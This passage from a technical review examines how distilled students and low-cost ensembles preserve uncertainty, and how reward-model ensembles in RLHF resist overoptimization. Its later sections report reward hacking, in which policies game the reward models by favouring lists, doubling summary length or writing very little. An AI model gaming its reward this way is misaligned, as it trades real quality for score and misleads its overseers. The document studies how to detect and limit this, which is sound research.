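Averaging ten ordinary ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 4.75 points, but averaging ten students raised it by only 1.41. Across all six designs, the students gained about a quarter to a half as much as the ordinary networks. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the students have less variety because each has already learned most of the ensemble's features. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiments measured accuracy rather than variety.

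What disagreement remains also has a different meaning. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, provide a clear example with linear regression. Let the teacher have weights $\theta_T$, and fit each student by least squares to the teacher's outputs on a random resample $X_I$ of the inputs. Provided the resample determines a unique solution, the student's weights are

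$$\theta_S=(X_I^\top X_I)^{-1}X_I^\top(X_I\theta_T)=\theta_T$$

Every student is identical to the teacher, so their disagreement is zero even if the teacher learned from very little data. Students fitted to resamples of the real, noisy labels would differ, and the difference would grow with fewer labels. Comparing students of one teacher therefore shows how well the transfer set determines the teacher's function, rather than how well the original data determined the answer.

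Student networks don't copy their teacher exactly, so students of the same teacher can differ. Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, an early language model, into the smaller DistilGPT2. When they slightly perturbed the students' pretrained weights before distillation, the students diverged considerably from one another and lost some of their similarity to the teacher. Twenty students with the same starting weights and teacher outputs were almost identical, so the differences came from the perturbations, which may also have damaged what the students had learned in pretraining. Small networks trained from scratch were much less sensitive to perturbations.

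### Does a language-model student keep its teacher's uncertainty?

Cui and Pei also measured how varied each student's own answers were. The students trained on one randomly sampled teacher answer to each of a set of biomedical questions, and their answers covered a narrower range than the teacher's. Sampling once per question doesn't bias the loss, which on average is still lowest when the student matches the teacher's full distribution. But a flexible student that gets one answer per question can learn to put most of its probability on that answer.

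Training the student on several of the teacher's answers per question helped somewhat. Cui and Pei tested whether the student's answers varied most on the same questions as the teacher's. The teacher's variability explained 7.1% of the variation in the student's with one answer per question and 13.8% with five. Their best correction reached 15.2%, but a model fine-tuned on the real answers without any teacher reached 15.1%.

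The narrowing was not universal, since the 20 nearly identical students gave slightly more varied answers than their teacher. Cui and Pei also report that small classifiers preserved their teachers' entropy, but their test was very lenient. It counted two average entropies as equal if their one-standard-deviation ranges overlapped, and those ranges show how much entropy varies between inputs, not how uncertain the average is. On a dataset of forest types, a neural network's average entropy over 10,000 examples fell from 0.459 for the teacher to 0.221 for the student, far too large a change to be chance. On handwritten digits, it rose slightly, from 0.027 to 0.035. These students learned only from the teacher's top label, not from the soft targets that could have preserved the entropy.

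*Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) reaches what seems to be the opposite conclusion, that students inherit their teacher's epistemic uncertainty. The paper treats this as harmful, because a student may have been rightly confident before it copied an uncertain teacher. Its method therefore skips training batches on which the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not.

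Like Cui and Pei, Sengupta and colleagues distilled single teachers, so neither study measures what happens to the disagreement in an ensemble. Sengupta and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information among Monte Carlo dropout samples, usually only three. This estimate does not necessarily reflect the uncertainty that the training data left unresolved. They checked that it was above zero for every text in a sample and varied between texts, but did not check whether it matched the disagreement among separately trained models.

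Their own figures also fit poorly with the claim that the student inherits the teacher's uncertainty. They compared the uncertainty of a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Ordinary distillation reduced the distance only from 0.840 to 0.836. If the student had taken on the teacher's uncertainty, the distance should have fallen much further. Even a distance of zero would not have shown inheritance, because two models can have the same overall distribution of uncertainty and be unsure about different questions.

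## Distilling the spread of an ensemble's predictions

A student that learns only an ensemble's average prediction loses the disagreement, because many different sets of members have the same average. The student can instead learn how widely the members' predictions vary. Some students output a probability distribution over predictions, and others output a separate prediction for each member. The difficulty for both kinds is that the student usually learns from the ensemble's own training data, where the members agree most.

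### Predicting a distribution over predictions

Malinin and colleagues called this task ensemble distribution distillation. Their student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes, it is a curve over the values between 0 and 1 that the first class's probability could take. The network converts each class score $z_c$ into a positive number, $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$. The sum of these numbers, $\alpha_0$, is the total concentration, and together they set the average prediction and the spread around it:

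$$\bar p(c)=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[p(c)]=\frac{\bar p(c)\,(1-\bar p(c))}{\alpha_0+1}$$

Suppose one ensemble member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other member gives it 0.1. The mean of these probabilities is 0.5 and their variance is 0.16. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance needs a total concentration of 0.25/0.16 − 1, or about 0.56. If the members instead give 0.51 and 0.49, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance is only 0.0001, so the total concentration is 2,499. A student trained to match the average prediction would output 0.5 in both cases.

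Training treats the members' predictions as draws from the student's Dirichlet and makes them as likely as possible. The loss on one input is

$$L=-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\ln p_m(c)$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The members enter this loss through the average of their log probabilities, so two ensembles with the same average prediction can produce different students.

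The student's mutual information then follows from a single forward pass:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\Big]$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the Dirichlet with matching variance has a mutual information of 0.409 nats, compared with 0.368 for the members themselves. Maximizing the likelihood doesn't match the variance exactly, and gives a total concentration of about 1.29 and a mutual information of 0.262 nats. Even a perfectly trained student would therefore misestimate the disagreement between these members, because a Dirichlet can't match the distribution of two opposed predictions.

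With more than two classes, the single number $\alpha_0$ must describe the spread of every class's probability. Suppose one member predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another predicts (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). They disagree about the first two classes and agree on the third, but any Dirichlet that spreads out the first two must also spread out the third.

### The original tests

Malinin and colleagues first tested the method on points arranged in three spirals, with an ensemble of 100 small networks. The student separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly near the training data. Further away, its mutual information was low in some regions where the ensemble's members disagreed. They then added a ring of distant points to the transfer set, with the ensemble's predictions for them, and the student learned to predict high uncertainty there.

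The experiments with photographs also used extra images, which came from CIFAR-100 when the main data were CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 when the main data were CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. These images need no labels, and nobody has to mark them as unfamiliar, because the ensemble supplies all the targets.

The table shows how often each model gave an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The score is mutual information for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students, and entropy for the single network and the student of the average.

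| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Single network | Student of the average | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images | Ensemble of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scenes | 91.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100, scenes | 75.6% | 73.8% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 70.5% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
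| Tiny ImageNet, scenes | 67.5% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 78.8% |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the student trained with extra images came within two points of the ensemble, while the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction did worse than an ordinary network. Here, the learned spread added useful information to the average prediction. On scenes, the Dirichlet student trained without extra images scored 80.6% with total uncertainty and 83.8% with mutual information. The extra images didn't help on Tiny ImageNet, even when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which closely resembles the CIFAR-10 images added to the transfer set.

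These scores measure how well the student ranks images by uncertainty, but the level of its uncertainty was less accurate. It was close to the ensemble's on familiar CIFAR-10 images and consistently higher on unfamiliar ones, so a user switching from the ensemble to the student would need a new threshold. Malinin and colleagues suggest two causes. The members' predictions probably don't follow a Dirichlet distribution on unfamiliar images, and maximum likelihood severely penalizes a student that gives almost no probability to a prediction some member made, which leads the student to learn too wide a distribution.

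Accuracy also fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.0% for a single network, 6.2% for the ensemble, 6.7% for the student of the average and 7.3% for the Dirichlet student.

### Many classes

On tasks with many classes, the original loss stops working. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to begin converging on ImageNet. They traced the problem to the gradient with respect to a class score:

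$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=\alpha_c\Big(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln p_m(c)\Big)$$

In an example with 1,000 classes, a new student has every $\alpha_c$ equal to 1, and the ensemble members give the right class a probability of 0.9999 and split the rest equally among the other 999. The size of the gradient is about 7.5 for the right class. It is about 8.6 for each wrong class, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Added up, the gradients for the wrong classes are more than a thousand times as large as the gradient for the right one. With ordinary log loss, the right class accounts for half of the total. The student is therefore trained mainly to match tiny probabilities that hardly matter.

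Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the members' individual predictions with a *proxy target*, a Dirichlet that summarizes them. It has the ensemble's average prediction, and its total concentration for *K* classes is

$$\beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2R},\qquad R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$$

*R* is the *reverse mutual information*, which measures divergence from the average to each member instead of from each member to the average. The student minimizes the KL divergence from its own Dirichlet to the proxy. In this direction, the gradient for the right class doesn't become negligible as the number of classes grows.

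For stability, they also add 1 to every parameter of both Dirichlets, which rules out distributions that put most of their weight at opposite extremes. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives a $\beta_0$ of about 0.98. Adding 1 to each parameter then gives the proxy a single peak at 0.5, a prediction that neither member made, and mutual information of about 0.14 nats, compared with 0.368 for the ensemble. Ryabinin and colleagues accept this kind of loss because they want the proxy to rank inputs as the ensemble does, not to reproduce separate clusters of predictions.

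They distilled ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The student reached 77.1% accuracy, while a single network reached 75.9% and the ensemble 79.0%. The next table shows how well reverse mutual information identified four kinds of unusual image. For the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction, the table uses ordinary entropy instead.

| Unusual images | Ensemble | Proxy target | Dirichlet student | Student of the average |
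|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects outside the ImageNet classes | 62.7% | 62.9% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 86.7% | 86.5% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Corrupted photographs | 77.5% | 77.3% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drawings and other artistic versions | 84.1% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The proxy target detected all four kinds almost exactly as well as the ensemble, so reducing ten predictions to one Dirichlet lost little of the ranking. The student, however, performed close to chance on objects outside the ImageNet classes, because it had learned the ensemble's spread on training images and did not extend it correctly to these objects. On the other three kinds, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction did better with simple entropy.

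Translation gave stronger evidence for the method. Ten networks translated English into German, choosing among 40,000 word fragments at each step. The researchers then tested them on sentences that were already in German. A single network was usually more confident on these than on English, and its entropy identified the wrong language only 32.8% of the time. The ensemble's disagreement identified it 82.4% of the time, the Dirichlet student's disagreement 70.9%, and the entropy of a student trained on the average prediction 35.4%. With French sentences, the figures were 27.1%, 73.6%, 60.1% and 15.6%, in the same order. The Dirichlet student therefore kept much of the useful information in the ensemble's disagreement, which the average prediction does not contain.

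### Intervals instead of a Dirichlet

In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) train the student to predict an interval for each class instead of a Dirichlet. They object to the Dirichlet partly because no true one exists for the student to learn from. Each interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives the class. The *credal set* contains every list of probabilities that lies within these intervals and sums to 1.

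For *C* classes, the student has 2*C* + 1 outputs: a best prediction, the length of each interval, and a number for the position of the best prediction within the intervals. It learns the best prediction with log loss and the other outputs with squared error. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set measures epistemic uncertainty. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, this difference is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, which equals the mutual information.

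Intervals don't reflect how many members lie near each end, so one unusual member can determine the result. If four members predict 0.9 and one predicts 0.1, the mutual information falls to 0.248 nats, but the interval and its uncertainty stay the same.

Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five networks and tested how well the students could tell CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and corrupted images. They report that the students did as well as or better than several baselines, including Dirichlet students and the ensembles themselves. As with the Dirichlet students, better detection than the ensemble doesn't show that a student reproduced the ensemble's disagreement.

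### One head for each member

A Dirichlet or a credal set describes each input separately. If the ensemble splits between "cow" and "camel" on two photographs, neither shows whether the same members said "cow" both times. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, keep that information by giving the student one head per member. Head *m* learns only from member *m*:

$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m\,\|\,q_m\big)$$

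where $q_m$ is the head's prediction. Heads on one trunk usually converge because they all learn the same labels, but here each has its own target. Training starts with a single head that learns the ensemble's average. The program then copies this head once per member and trains the copies on their separate targets.

Tran and colleagues distilled 50 ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each head contained a copy of the network's last block of layers.

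| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Student of the average | 89.3% | 0.360 | – |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.0280 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.0074 |

Hydra had the best accuracy and log loss of the three students, but it retained only 7% of the ensemble's mutual information, compared with 27% for the Dirichlet student. Hydra has a separate head for each ensemble member, but the heads almost always made the same predictions. These figures don't support the paper's description of Hydra as preserving diversity, although the paper does acknowledge that Hydra and the Dirichlet student both fell well short of the ensemble.

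Results under shift were mixed. Hydra's mutual information was closer to the ensemble's than the Dirichlet student's was on house numbers (an average difference of 0.361 compared with 0.392) and much closer on rotated digits (0.053 compared with 0.294). On images shifted sideways, the Dirichlet student was closer (0.133 compared with 0.165 for Hydra). Larger heads brought Hydra closer to the ensemble on those images, but even with standard heads it had 14 times as many parameters as a single ResNet-20 and needed almost seven times the computation.

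### Members as draws from a process

*Gaussian distillation*, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, produces whole functions without a head for each member. It treats the ensemble's members as random draws from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For a single output, a draw is

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^{\top}Z$$

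The student network computes the average function μ(*x*) and a list of numbers Φ(*x*), which give the directions in which members differ on that input. *Z* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. Drawing *Z* once and keeping it fixed gives a complete function that applies across inputs, much as fixing the index of an epinet does.

The model also learns how differences on one input relate to differences on another. If *Z* is a single number and Φ is 2 on two images, a draw of *Z* = 1 raises the score on both. If Φ is 2 on the first image and −2 on the second, the same draw raises the first score and lowers the second. The spread on each image is the same in both cases, but the joint predictions differ.

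The *Z* corresponding to each member of the original ensemble is unknown, so training alternates between estimating the likely values of *Z* for each member, given the current student, and updating the student given those values. Hydra instead learns one fixed set of head weights per member, which Park and colleagues argue makes its estimates prone to bias.

The method performed well on CIFAR-100. The "separate small networks" in the table each learned from one ensemble member and shared no weights. LatentBE is a student model based on BatchEnsemble.

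| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Separate small networks | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Hydra | 77.4% | 1.291 | 12.7% |
| LatentBE | 79.6% | 1.011 | 13.4% |
| Dirichlet student with proxy target | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% |
| Gaussian distillation | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% |

The Dirichlet student had the best calibration of the distilled models, so Gaussian distillation did not perform best on every measure, as Park and colleagues suggest. The Dirichlet student's accuracy is surprisingly low, given how well the same approach worked on ImageNet. This may partly reflect how they trained it.

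They also distilled four LoRA-tuned language models into a smaller one. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gaussian distillation had a log loss of 0.666, compared with 0.903 for Hydra and 0.840 for the original ensemble. All these results measure the quality of the combined predictions, not how much the draws disagree or whether that disagreement grows on unfamiliar inputs. In their test of distribution shift, they swapped the labels of CIFAR-10 classes and retrained the last layer, so it measures how easily the student adapts.

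The designs therefore keep different things, even when they work perfectly:

| Student | What it gives for each input | Members to follow across inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | An average and one overall spread | None |
| Credal | A range for each class | None |
| Hydra | One prediction per original member | One for each original member |
| Gaussian distillation | An average and a response to *Z* | One for each fixed draw of *Z* |

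### Too little disagreement to learn from

Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so all members of an ensemble give the correct class a probability close to 1 on that data. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 made nearly identical predictions on the training images. These images therefore give a student almost no disagreement to learn from, whatever form its output takes.

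In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the member that uses the background and the member that uses the animal make the same predictions on every training photograph. A Dirichlet student can fit these predictions by predicting no spread, and two Hydra heads can fit them by both using the background. Both heads would then classify a cow on sand as a camel, although the original members disagree. Each head represents its member only on inputs where training has made their predictions match.

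Nam and colleagues' remedy is to change the training images slightly so that the members' differences appear. For each image, the program picks one member *T* at random and a list *w* of random numbers between −1 and 1, one per class. It then moves the image a small step η in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the member's outputs:

$$\tilde x=x+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}T(x)\big)}{\lVert\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}T(x)\big)\rVert}$$

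Each member of the student, which is a BatchEnsemble, then learns its own teacher's prediction on the altered image.

Suppose two teachers both score "cow" 4 points above "camel", giving "cow" a probability of 0.982. A small change to the background lowers the first teacher's margin to 1 and the second's only to 3.5, so their probabilities become 0.731 and 0.971, and the student has a difference to learn. A student that matches a teacher on an image and on slightly altered versions of it must also match how the teacher's output changes with the pixels. These rates of change can show that one teacher uses the background and the other the animal, even if they agree on every original photograph.

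Nam and colleagues say random noise would be less efficient because most random directions don't change an image in a meaningful way. Their method also relies on the teachers responding in related ways. Otherwise, a step chosen for one teacher could act like an adversarial attack, an alteration designed to cause mistakes, and make the teachers disagree completely.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Nam and colleagues found that the altered images made the student's members more diverse and improved its performance, especially its uncertainty estimates. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) later combined a new way of altering the images with LatentBE. Slightly altered images are still close to the training images, so they may not reveal what the teachers would do with house numbers or drone photographs.

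Another option is to distill on data that the teachers never trained on. Park and colleagues recommend held-out validation data, because their theory bounds the student's error on a new input by its error on the nearest distillation input plus a term that grows with the distance between the two. This suits familiar inputs, but the guarantee weakens for less familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues' extra images address that problem, but choosing them requires guessing which kinds of unfamiliar input will matter.

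### Language-model students that beat their teachers

In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) applied Dirichlet students to text classification with Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. For one teacher, they gave a single model the same question in several differently worded prompts and averaged its answers, with a learned weight for each prompt. Disagreement among these answers therefore reflects sensitivity to wording, not disagreement between separately trained networks. The student answered 11 to 36 times as fast.

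They trained the student on Amazon reviews and then tested whether mutual information could identify texts from other sources.

| Other texts | Mutual information, teacher | Mutual information, student | Detection, teacher | Detection, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.02 | 0.02 | 47% | 82% |
| YouTube comments | 0.08 | 0.03 | 89% | 90% |
| Yahoo questions | 0.13 | 0.08 | 92% | 95% |

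The student detected the film reviews far better than its teacher, which scored about 47%, slightly worse than chance. A student that faithfully copied the teacher's disagreement would have scored about the same. Nemani and colleagues caution that the improvement cannot have come from the teacher, and attribute it to side effects such as stopping training early or the constraints of the Dirichlet distribution. The Yahoo result is also hard to interpret, because that task has ten classes and the Amazon task only two, so uncertainty can reach higher values on Yahoo whatever the model has learned.

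On YouTube comments, the student had less than half of the teacher's mutual information. The student's design limits this value to 0.193 nats on a two-class task, because each Dirichlet parameter is 1 plus a positive number and the widest possible spread is therefore a flat distribution over all probabilities. An ensemble whose members contradict each other with complete certainty can reach 0.693 nats. Most of the student's extra uncertainty on the comments came from the other component, its estimate of data uncertainty, which averaged 0.57 compared with the teacher's 0.17.

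Another experiment, with a different teacher, showed that a student's calibration can improve even when it loses its separate estimate of disagreement. Nemani and colleagues fixed the total concentration at five times the number of classes for every input, so the spread of the student's predictions depended only on the average prediction. On film reviews, calibration error fell from 1.9% to 0.3% and accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.9%.

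### Detecting unknown network traffic

The most rigorous recent test, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026), gave a much worse result. Abbasi trained networks to recognize 102 internet services from the size and timing of encrypted packets. The teacher was an ensemble of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total, and the students had about 101,000. Abbasi fixed the hypotheses and methods before computing any test results, then tested the models on data from up to 35 weeks after training.

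One hypothesis was that a Dirichlet student with a proxy target would detect unknown services better than a student of the average. It did worse. Abbasi tested this with two scores of equal standing, the highest class probability and the *energy score*, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores:

$$E(x)=\ln\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}$$

With the energy score, the Dirichlet student ranked known and unknown traffic correctly 74.2% of the time, the lowest of any model in the comparison. The student trained on the average reached 83.4%, a student trained without a teacher 83.5%, and the ensemble 83.6%. With the highest class probability as the score, the Dirichlet student was only slightly behind the student trained on the average, 83.5% to 84.3%.

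In Ryabinin and colleagues' version of the Dirichlet student, the energy score increases with the total concentration. If Abbasi's student works the same way, the poor result means the spread it learned was a bad indicator of unfamiliar traffic.

Abbasi gives several reasons not to apply this result to distribution distillation in general. The ensemble's members disagreed little, so there was little spread for the student to learn. The task had about 100 classes, and the original likelihood loss was unstable on it. The proxy target also capped the total concentration at 10,000, which Abbasi thinks made the loss depend mostly on the overall size of the class scores. Under Ryabinin and colleagues' formula, the target reaches that cap whenever the reverse mutual information falls below 101/20,000, or about 0.005 nats. Below that level, the student gets the same target concentration however closely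 the members agree.

The evidence that the members disagreed little is weak. Abbasi points out that, on average, single members detected unknown traffic almost as well as the whole ensemble, within 1.5 percentage points. But members can be equally good detectors and still disagree about individual cases.

In a later, exploratory analysis, Abbasi ignored the students' outputs and measured how far each input's internal features lay from those of the training data. By two such measures, the Dirichlet student beat the student of the average by 7.7 and 4.3 points and was among the best models, so its training had evidently produced useful features. This doesn't validate the predicted spread, though, because feature distances can be used to detect unfamiliar traffic even if they hold no information about what the ensemble's members would have predicted.

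## Cheap ensembles in reward models and reinforcement learning

A benchmark tests an ensemble on fixed inputs that nobody chose to exploit its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning trains a model called the *policy*, which chooses actions or writes responses, to raise the score it receives. If an ensemble supplies that score, the policy moves toward whatever the ensemble overrates. Disagreement between members can serve as a warning when only some of them overrate a response, but there is no warning for responses that all of them overrate, and training favors those responses.

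Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a falsely high score from every member. In a benchmark of randomly drawn responses, this would affect 0.1% of the results. But if a system draws 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of drawing at least one such response is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 12,500 draws it is almost certain. If the members of a cheap ensemble share more of their mistakes, more responses get falsely high scores from all of them, and the policy has more such responses to find.

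### Reward models and penalties for disagreement

A *reward model* is a network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. If *r* is the score, the model gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_2$ to response $y_1$ as

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt and σ turns any number into a probability. Training a language model to earn high scores from a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a while the scores often keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which is known as overoptimization or reward hacking.

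Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways to penalize disagreement among *k* reward models. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$R_{\text{low}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2$$

The table applies both rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

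| Response | Scores from five members | Average | Lowest score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Poor, overrated by some members | 1.0, 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Poor, overrated by all members | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The plain average ranks the sound response last. Both penalties put the sound response above the one that only some members overrate, but neither lowers the score of the response that all members overrate.

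A cheap ensemble might give the same averages, but with its members' scores five times closer together. The response that some members overrate would then have a lowest score of 2.6, and its variance would fall from 2.5 to 0.1, giving a penalized score of 2.95. It would now rank above the sound response under both rules. Raising λ 25-fold would fix the variance rule if disagreement shrank by the same factor on every response, but the lowest-score rule has no setting to adjust.

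Two reward models can also appear to disagree because their scores are very different, even when they rank every response the same way. This can happen because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change its preferences. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two responses' scores in each training pair toward zero.

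### Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its judgments as the true standard. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialization of their output layers and the order of their training data. These ensembles were therefore already a lower-compute substitute for independently pretrained ones.

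In one test, the system drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one the ensemble scored highest. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved about 30% more true reward than single reward models did on average, and about 75% more when some labels were wrong. True reward did not fall as the number of draws grew with either penalty, but it did fall with a plain average when some labels were wrong. The plain average ignores disagreement, so Coste and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that the disagreement revealed some of the errors.

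Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The penalties reduced it, but the researchers also had to add a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original policy to stop it. With a single reward model, this policy penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, and that considerably reduced the true reward.

### Separate pretraining helped more

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and came to a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared ensembles of five models pretrained from different seeds to ensembles of five that shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

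On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared pretraining also tended to share mistakes, and they rated one another's top choices much higher than models with other pretraining seeds did.

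The researchers also tracked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked responses during RLHF. The rankings became less similar as the policy trained, so disagreement grew under the shift that optimization created. They were also substantially less similar when the models had different pretraining seeds, which suggests that sharing pretraining reduced disagreement. This is consistent with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that language models that branch late lose most of their spread.

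Separate pretraining also gave better final responses. A larger reward model preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model to one from the original policy 85.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Sharing pretraining, which takes less compute, thus kept 2.0 of the 4.7 points that the ensemble with separate pretraining gained over a single model.

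These three figures come from plain averages, so they show that independent pretraining made the average more reliable, but not that disagreement identified errors. Subtracting the standard deviation generally made little difference, and the average usually did about as well as any other rule. This weakens the case for penalizing disagreement, which Coste and colleagues' results support, although the two studies differ in too many ways to determine why their results differ.

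Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that the policy developed even when five separately pretrained models supplied the reward:

- As a helpful assistant, it wrote about half of its answers as lists, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original text doubled too.
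- When the reward was for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Every member rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize. On the factual accuracy task, separate pretraining gave hardly any advantage over shared pretraining, perhaps because all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes responses far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They think dropout sampling and epinets may have the same weakness.

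Even the measured improvement may be overstated. The larger reward model used to score the results was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

### Shared encoders and LoRA adapters

A reward ensemble takes less computation if its members share an encoder, the part of the network that turns a response into features. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one encoder and three linear output heads. The encoder came from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a public language model, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version supplied the true reward. Over 15 epochs of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the three heads achieved about as much true reward as one trained with three complete reward models.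 Both outperformed a policy trained with a single reward model. The heads needed one epoch of training, compared with three for the complete models.

This result is a success in final reward, but it doesn't show that the heads detected errors as well as complete models would. Final reward can rise for other reasons, such as a more accurate average or a better encoder. Linear heads on one encoder also tend to converge, though a single epoch may be too short for that. The three complete models were easier to match than they might seem, because they were built from the same OPT checkpoint and so shared their pretraining.

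Members with LoRA adapters can differ in how they compute features as well as in how they use them. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a different kind of reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. That result is consistent with an advantage from sharing less of the network, but it again concerns the outcome of optimization, not disagreement between members. LoRA reward ensembles vary only the fine-tuning, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, so their members share any error from pretraining.

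*UMM-RM* also describes work that averages the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model may be more robust than any of the original models, but it gives only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

A researcher could test error detection directly by taking responses from a partly optimized policy, obtaining the true reward for each, and checking whether the ensemble disagreed most where its average was most wrong. Repeating the test with an ensemble of separately pretrained models would show how much worse the cheap ensemble is at detecting errors.

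### Value networks that learn from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. A *value network* estimates how much reward will eventually follow if the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. If the network overrates an action that is missing from the data, the policy learns to choose it, and no new experience corrects the mistake.

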